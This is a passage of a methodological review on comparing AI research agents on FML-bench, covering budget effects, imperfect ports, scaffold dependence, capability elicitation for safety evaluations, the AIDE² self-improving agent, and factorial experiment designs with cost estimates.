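Other studies suggest that the interaction can be large. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better ways to train language models with reinforcement learning. With the same search strategy, test accuracy was 39.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 61.5% with Opus 4.8. The standard training method scored 44.0% without any search, so the strategy did worse than the standard method with Haiku and better with the other two models.

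Brilliantov and colleagues found that their single-session agent matched or beat four more elaborate systems with every frontier model they tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate systems had a higher average, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Weaker models may therefore benefit more from an external strategy.

The ranking of search rules can also change with the model. Toledo and colleagues found that greedy search had a slightly higher gold medal rate than Monte Carlo tree search with DeepSeek R1 (27% versus 25.7%), but a slightly lower one with o3 (28.7% versus 30.9%). Both differences are small enough to be noise.

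#### A budget that leaves thinking uncharged

Leaving thinking out of the budget could favor agents that deliberate at length, but this does not seem to have helped v2 against Autoresearch, since v2 used an average of 1.43 million tokens per run, 18% fewer than Autoresearch. v1 used the most, 2.29 million, and tied for last. OpenEvolve used only 0.93 million, so it might rank higher under a fixed token budget.

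Whether the budget is measured in time or in attempts can reverse a comparison. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compared two ways of directing an agent that writes fast low-level programs. One used a language model to choose the next attempt, and the other used a fixed tree-search formula. When both had 24 hours, the language model did better in 35 of 38 comparisons. When both had made the same number of attempts, it did better in only 15. Its advantage over 24 hours came mainly from completing 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Each method ran only once per problem, but the reversal is large.

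On FML-bench, a time limit would probably matter less, because the agents' average run times were similar. v2 was the slowest at 32.5 hours, compared with 29.4 for Autoresearch, so v2 would lose about a tenth of its experiments if it were limited to Autoresearch's time.

Budget length is likely to matter more. If we average each agent's best validation improvement so far over all 100 steps, Autoresearch leads with 0.176, followed by AIDE with 0.161 and v2 with 0.158. Autoresearch would therefore probably win under a shorter budget, although v2 might partly adapt because it sets its stage lengths as a share of the budget.

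A longer budget would not necessarily favor tree search either. When Toledo and colleagues extended their runs to 90 hours, greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search performed similarly for about 50 hours. Tree search then got worse as it overfitted to the validation data, while greedy search kept improving to about 53% before it also declined. A follow-up, *AIRA_2* (2026), reports an agent that improved only from the 81.5th to the 83.1st percentile when its time increased from 24 to 72 hours.

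#### Imperfect ports

Some ports are more faithful than others, but this does not bias the results in a simple way. v1 and AIDE changed least and finished joint last and third, respectively, while Autoresearch changed most and finished second.

AIRA's result is the most doubtful. The original agent beat AIDE in the study by Toledo and colleagues, but the version ported to FML-bench finished well behind it. The original tries to repair any program that crashes, with a limit of ten programs or 12 hours, and it is unclear whether the port does the same. Without this repair loop, AIRA may abandon good ideas because of simple coding errors, but with it, a single difficult repair could use up to a tenth of the agent's 100 steps.

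The standard score display may also affect agents unequally, because some strategies depend on richer feedback. When *LLMZero* hid every diagnostic signal from its agent except the reward, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. A strategy that interprets such signals well would gain no advantage from this on FML-bench, while Autoresearch needs only the score to decide whether to keep a change.

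## How much performance is given up, and when does that matter?

Nobody has measured how much performance the agents lose when their other modules are removed. Zou and colleagues ran only the stripped agents, and they acknowledge that they may underestimate what each agent could do in its full configuration. They say they ported the agents to make them comparable, not to reproduce their original scores. Measuring the loss would require running each agent in both forms, on the same tasks and with the same model.

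Removing some modules, such as The AI Scientist v1's paper writing and novelty filter, may leave performance unchanged or even improve it. Losing the original editor probably lowered some agents' performance more, especially that of Autoresearch, which could no longer open files and run commands before an experiment.

If removing the other modules lowered every agent's average by 0.02, the averages would understate the full agents' performance, but the differences between agents would stay the same. An unequal loss could change the ranking. Autoresearch would overtake The AI Scientist v2 if the full configuration helped it by 0.002 more than it helped v2. v1 would catch up with v2 only if the full configuration helped v1 by 0.061 more, which is almost half of v1's average improvement. So even though the loss hasn't been measured, the large gaps on FML-bench are less likely to be reversed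 than the small ones.

### A production version of AIDE

The nearest evidence comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a study of AIDE², a system that designs agents. Its researchers work at Weco, the company that develops AIDE. They ran Weco's production agent, AIDE<sub>human</sub>, on the same 18 tasks, with three rounds of 100 steps, GPT-5.4 as the backbone model and A100 GPUs. They also ran AIDE<sub>0</sub>, a pared-down version of AIDE, and AIDE<sub>85</sub>, which AIDE² produced by repeatedly rewriting AIDE<sub>0</sub>.

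| Agent | Average improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE<sub>85</sub> | 0.199 | 0.011 |
| AIDE<sub>human</sub> | 0.196 | 0.010 |
| The AI Scientist v2 (port) | 0.193 | 0.013 |
| Autoresearch (port) | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| AIDE (port) | 0.178 | 0.012 |
| AIDE<sub>0</sub> | 0.150 | 0.009 |

The standard errors for the three ports are the estimates from the previous section. Weco's researchers left out AdaptiveSearch, which averaged 0.208, because they wanted to compare their agent with agents that other teams had developed independently of the benchmark.

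The production agent, AIDE<sub>human</sub>, beat all six ported agents, but its lead over v2 was only 0.003, or about 0.2 standard errors. Its lead over the port of AIDE was 0.018, or 1.2 standard errors. A rough 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from −0.013 to 0.049, so AIDE<sub>human</sub> could be slightly worse than the port or considerably better.

Even a precise estimate of this lead would not measure how much performance an agent loses when its other modules are removed. AIDE<sub>human</sub> is the result of two years of development, not the original AIDE with its modules put back. The paper says that AIDE<sub>human</sub>'s architecture is largely the same as AIDE<sub>0</sub>'s, but does not list the differences or say whether it used FML-bench's shared editor. AIDE<sub>0</sub> has a reviewer model that reads each program's output and extracts the score and other feedback,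 while the ported agents get a standard score display. Weco's researchers also took the results for the six ports from Zou and colleagues instead of running those agents themselves.

AIDE<sub>0</sub> is another stripped version of AIDE. Weco's researchers removed the parts specific to machine learning and kept the tree search. It scored 0.028 below the FML-bench port, a larger gap than between the port and the production agent. The difference is 1.9 standard errors, so it could be chance, but it suggests that how researchers strip an agent may matter as much as whether they strip it.

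The production agent's advantage also varied by benchmark. It beat AIDE<sub>0</sub> by 0.046 on FML-bench and by three percentile points on a set of Kaggle competitions. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests, it scored slightly lower (1,511 versus 1,536, with standard errors of about 35). So probably no single figure describes how much performance an agent loses when it is simplified.

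#### What AIDE² changed

In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of the current best research agent, tests the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if its solutions score better on hidden data. Over eight days, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The last of these, AIDE<sub>85</sub>, beat AIDE<sub>0</sub> on FML-bench by 0.049, or 3.4 standard errors.

AIDE<sub>85</sub> differs from AIDE<sub>0</sub> in three main ways:

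- **Search policy.** AIDE<sub>0</sub> always improves its best program, so most of its programs can descend from a single draft. AIDE<sub>85</sub> writes drafts in five styles, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite." It usually picks a style with a formula that balances good results against styles it has rarely tried, and then improves the best program in that style. Every five steps, it also takes the best program overall and continues it in a different style.
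- **Shorter context.** AIDE<sub>0</sub> puts every earlier program and its output into its prompts for new ideas. AIDE<sub>85</sub> includes only a short summary. By the end of an FML-bench run, its prompts were about 50 times shorter.
- **Failure memory.** When at least 15% of its programs have bugs, AIDE<sub>85</sub> adds up to three recurring error messages to its prompts, so the model can avoid repeating those mistakes.

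The researchers cannot say which of these changes helped, because they did not remove them one at a time. Each rewrite also built on the ones before it, so its measured benefit may depend on them. Some of the changes may have no effect. For example, AIDE² added a rule to avoid choosing programs that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on completed runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

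AIDE<sub>0</sub>'s prompts exceeded the model's length limit in five of its 54 FML-bench runs, ending those runs early. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.049, because each of the five runs would have had to lose about 0.53, which is more than the best result on most tasks. The shorter prompts may still have helped in other ways, for example by making it easier for the model to find the relevant information.

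The proposals that AIDE² rejected are closer to tests of single changes. Adding separate populations with migration, as in OpenEvolve, lowered the grade from about 0.71 to 0.69. Exploring more when progress stalls, an idea similar to AdaptiveSearch, lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.70. Passing scores up the tree, as AIRA does, made a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Each result comes from one implementation, on different tasks and with a smaller model, so none shows that the idea itself is bad.

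FML-bench defines search strategy to include memory and prompts, so all three of AIDE<sub>85</sub>'s main changes count as search strategy. The improvement over AIDE<sub>0</sub> is therefore good evidence that strategy in this broad sense matters, but it is not good evidence that the shape of the search matters.

### Explaining a result or estimating what agents can do

A researcher who wants to know why one design beats another can accept lower scores to get a fair comparison. A safety evaluator usually cannot, because a test with a weak editor and no access to papers might falsely suggest that an AI system couldn't automate a dangerous kind of work.

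Evaluators call getting a model to perform at its best *capability elicitation*. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says it wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities," using better prompts, tools such as a command line, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticize each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

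Guidelines from METR (2024) similarly recommend giving a model "the best available scaffolding + tooling," though METR described its recommendations as informed guesses.

#### Does a shared setup underestimate agents?

METR has tested this concern directly. It usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and looks at the result, while in Triframe it generates several possible actions and picks the best. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that this setup is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models.

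METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) does not show that the two models it tested had longer time horizons in Claude Code and Codex than in ReAct and Triframe. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what we would expect if there were no difference. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

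The company-built agents might have done better with more preparation. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user, which suggests that a tool meant for interactive work may not suit a test without a human. METR also thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. But giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

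Starace (2026) found much larger effects in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only six for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but this was wrong.

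The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of scaffold design. It excludes runs affected by a software bug, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The scaffold that did worst with Opus also had different tools from the other two. Even so, a gap of this size would matter a great deal to an evaluator who had tried only one scaffold.

METR's result gives little reason to think that the FML-bench agents lost only a little performance. Even ReAct, the simpler of METR's two scaffolds, lets a model run a command, see what happened and respond, which FML-bench's shared editor does not allow. Direct access to files and commands had the largest effect in the study by Brilliantov and colleagues, so the FML-bench agents probably lost the most from not having it.

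#### The strongest configuration depends on the model

An evaluator also cannot find the best scaffold once and reuse it for every model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* compares AIDE<sub>0</sub> and AIDE<sub>85</sub> on three backbone models, with a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE<sub>85</sub>, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with AIDE<sub>0</sub>. A test that used only AIDE<sub>0</sub> would have underestimated the cheaper model. On the Kaggle competitions, however, switching to AIDE<sub>85</sub> made little difference to Fable 5's performance.

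Elicitation takes skilled work, so unequal effort can confound a comparison. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the rest. Adjusting a scaffold on the test tasks can also produce a score that does not carry over to new tasks. UK AISI therefore asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into development.

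The strongest configuration is not always the most relevant. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill and computing resources, so an evaluator may want to know what a model can do in a simple setup as well as an elaborate one.

FML-bench's scores should not be used to estimate what research agents can do. The v2 average of 0.193 comes from a stripped-down agent with a minimal editor and a model that newer ones have surpassed. It is best understood as a lower bound on what an agent with the same search strategy could achieve.

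### Three ways to handle a module

Researchers who compare agents can remove a module, give every agent the same version of it, or test every agent with and without it. Suppose the module is literature retrieval and the study compares two search strategies, A and B. The scores below are invented.

| Strategy | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
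| B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Agent A might beat agent B by 0.02 in a study that removes retrieval, but lose by 0.05 in a study that gives both agents the same retrieval module. Both results would be correct, but each would hold only for its own setup. The ranking could reverse like this if A makes small adjustments to existing code, for which papers are little help, while B looks for new methods.

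Only the study that tests both conditions would show the reversal. It would also measure the interaction between strategy and retrieval, which is the difference between the two gains (0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07). B's average lead over the two conditions is 0.015, which does not describe either one.

| Approach | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the module | Which strategy is better without it | Penalizes strategies that depend on the module |
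| Give every agent the same module | Which strategy is better with it | The module may suit some strategies better than others |
| Test with and without it | Both of these, and the interaction | Doubles the number of runs for each module |

Sharing a module is a good choice when most agents will have it in practice. AstaBench, for example, offers agents the same search tools. But an agent such as Autoresearch has no step for reading papers, so to add search, researchers would have to decide when it searches and how the results enter its prompts. They would then be testing a new agent, partly of their own design.

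Cai and colleagues used a small factorial design, testing every combination of branching and clearing the conversation. Branching raised the average score by 0.12 when the agent kept its conversation and by 0.16 when it did not, so the two techniques worked slightly better together.

#### Could three rounds detect a reversal?

On FML-bench, an agent's average has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.014. The interaction combines four averages and has a standard error of about 0.02.

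In the invented example, B's lead with retrieval and the interaction would both be about 3.5 standard errors, so three rounds per task would probably be enough to detect them. A's lead without retrieval would be only 1.4 standard errors. The study could show that retrieval helps B more than A, but not that A is better without retrieval.

Smaller interactions would be much harder to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.02, the study would need about 24 rounds per task instead of three.

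### What a fuller experiment would cost

The 324 runs in FML-bench's main experiment took an average of about 29.5 hours each, or roughly 9,600 hours in total. Testing every combination of four modules, such as retrieval, plot analysis, review and writing, would require 16 versions of each agent. That comes to 5,184 runs and about 153,000 hours, or more than 17 years on one graphics processor and about two months on 100.

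| Design | Versions of each agent | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped agents only, as in FML-bench | 1 | 324 | 9,600 |
| Stripped and full configurations | 2 | 648 | 19,100 |
| All combinations of two modules | 4 | 1,296 | 38,300 |
| Half of the combinations of four modules | 8 | 2,592 | 76,600 |
| All combinations of four modules | 16 | 5,184 | 153,000 |
| Half of the combinations, on six tasks | 8 | 864 | 25,500 |

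These figures assume the modules do not make a run longer. Starace, an independent researcher, could plan 6,255 runs because each run answers only one question, while a run on FML-bench trains models up to 100 times.

Testing each agent in its full configuration as well would take the fewest resources of any way to measure how much performance is lost by removing modules. It would double the size of the original experiment. It would show whether the ranking changes, but not which module was responsible for a loss.

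Researchers can also leave out writing and review if both come after the last experiment and the budget is measured in steps. That leaves retrieval and plot analysis, so they need only four versions of each agent.

#### Testing half of the combinations

When all four modules might matter, a fractional factorial design can reduce the number of runs by testing a chosen subset of the combinations. Researchers could run each agent in eight of the sixteen possible versions: with no modules, with all four, and with each of the six pairs.

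Every module is then present in four versions and absent from the other four. To estimate the effect of retrieval, for example, researchers compare these averages:

*effect of retrieval* = *average of the four versions with it* − *average of the four versions without it*

Each of the other modules is present in two of the four versions on each side of the comparison, so their separate effects cancel out. The design also uses every run to estimate the effect of every module. If researchers instead compared the stripped agent with four versions that each added a single module, they would need about 2.5 times as many runs to estimate each effect as precisely.

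With these eight versions, some interactions can't be told apart. The interaction between retrieval and plot analysis can't be separated from the interaction between review and writing, because both produce the same pattern across the versions. This is a minor problem if review and writing come after the search, since their interaction should then be zero. The effect of a single module also can't be separated from the interaction among the other three, which is usually small but not always.

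Because every agent runs in the same eight versions, researchers can still check whether retrieval helps one strategy more than another. They can also measure the total performance loss directly by comparing the stripped and full configurations, which are among the eight.

#### Using fewer tasks

Running fewer tasks saves money in any design. Weco's researchers ran 10 of ALE-Bench's 40 problems and 22 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, the reduced sets that each benchmark's creators recommend. Running six of FML-bench's 18 tasks with the half-size design would take about 25,500 hours, less than three times as many as the original experiment.

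This design would estimate a module's effect on one agent by comparing 72 runs with the module to 72 without it. If results on the six tasks vary as much as they do across all 18, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.034 on one agent, or a difference of about 0.05 between the module's effects on two agents. It would detect the large interaction of 0.07 in the reversal, but could easily miss differences as small as those among FML-bench's leaders.

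Choosing the six fastest tasks would be a mistake. Zou and colleagues class nine tasks as dense, meaning that agents made large gains for the distance they moved from the baseline code. Runs averaged about 21 hours on these tasks and about 38 hours on the sparse ones, so the fastest six would be mostly dense tasks, on which Autoresearch did best. A fairer set would include equal numbers of both kinds, and researchers would need to choose it before seeing the new results.

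Cutting the number of steps carries a similar risk, because it would favor agents that improve early. Using fewer tasks or fewer versions of each agent would save as much without shortening each strategy's run.
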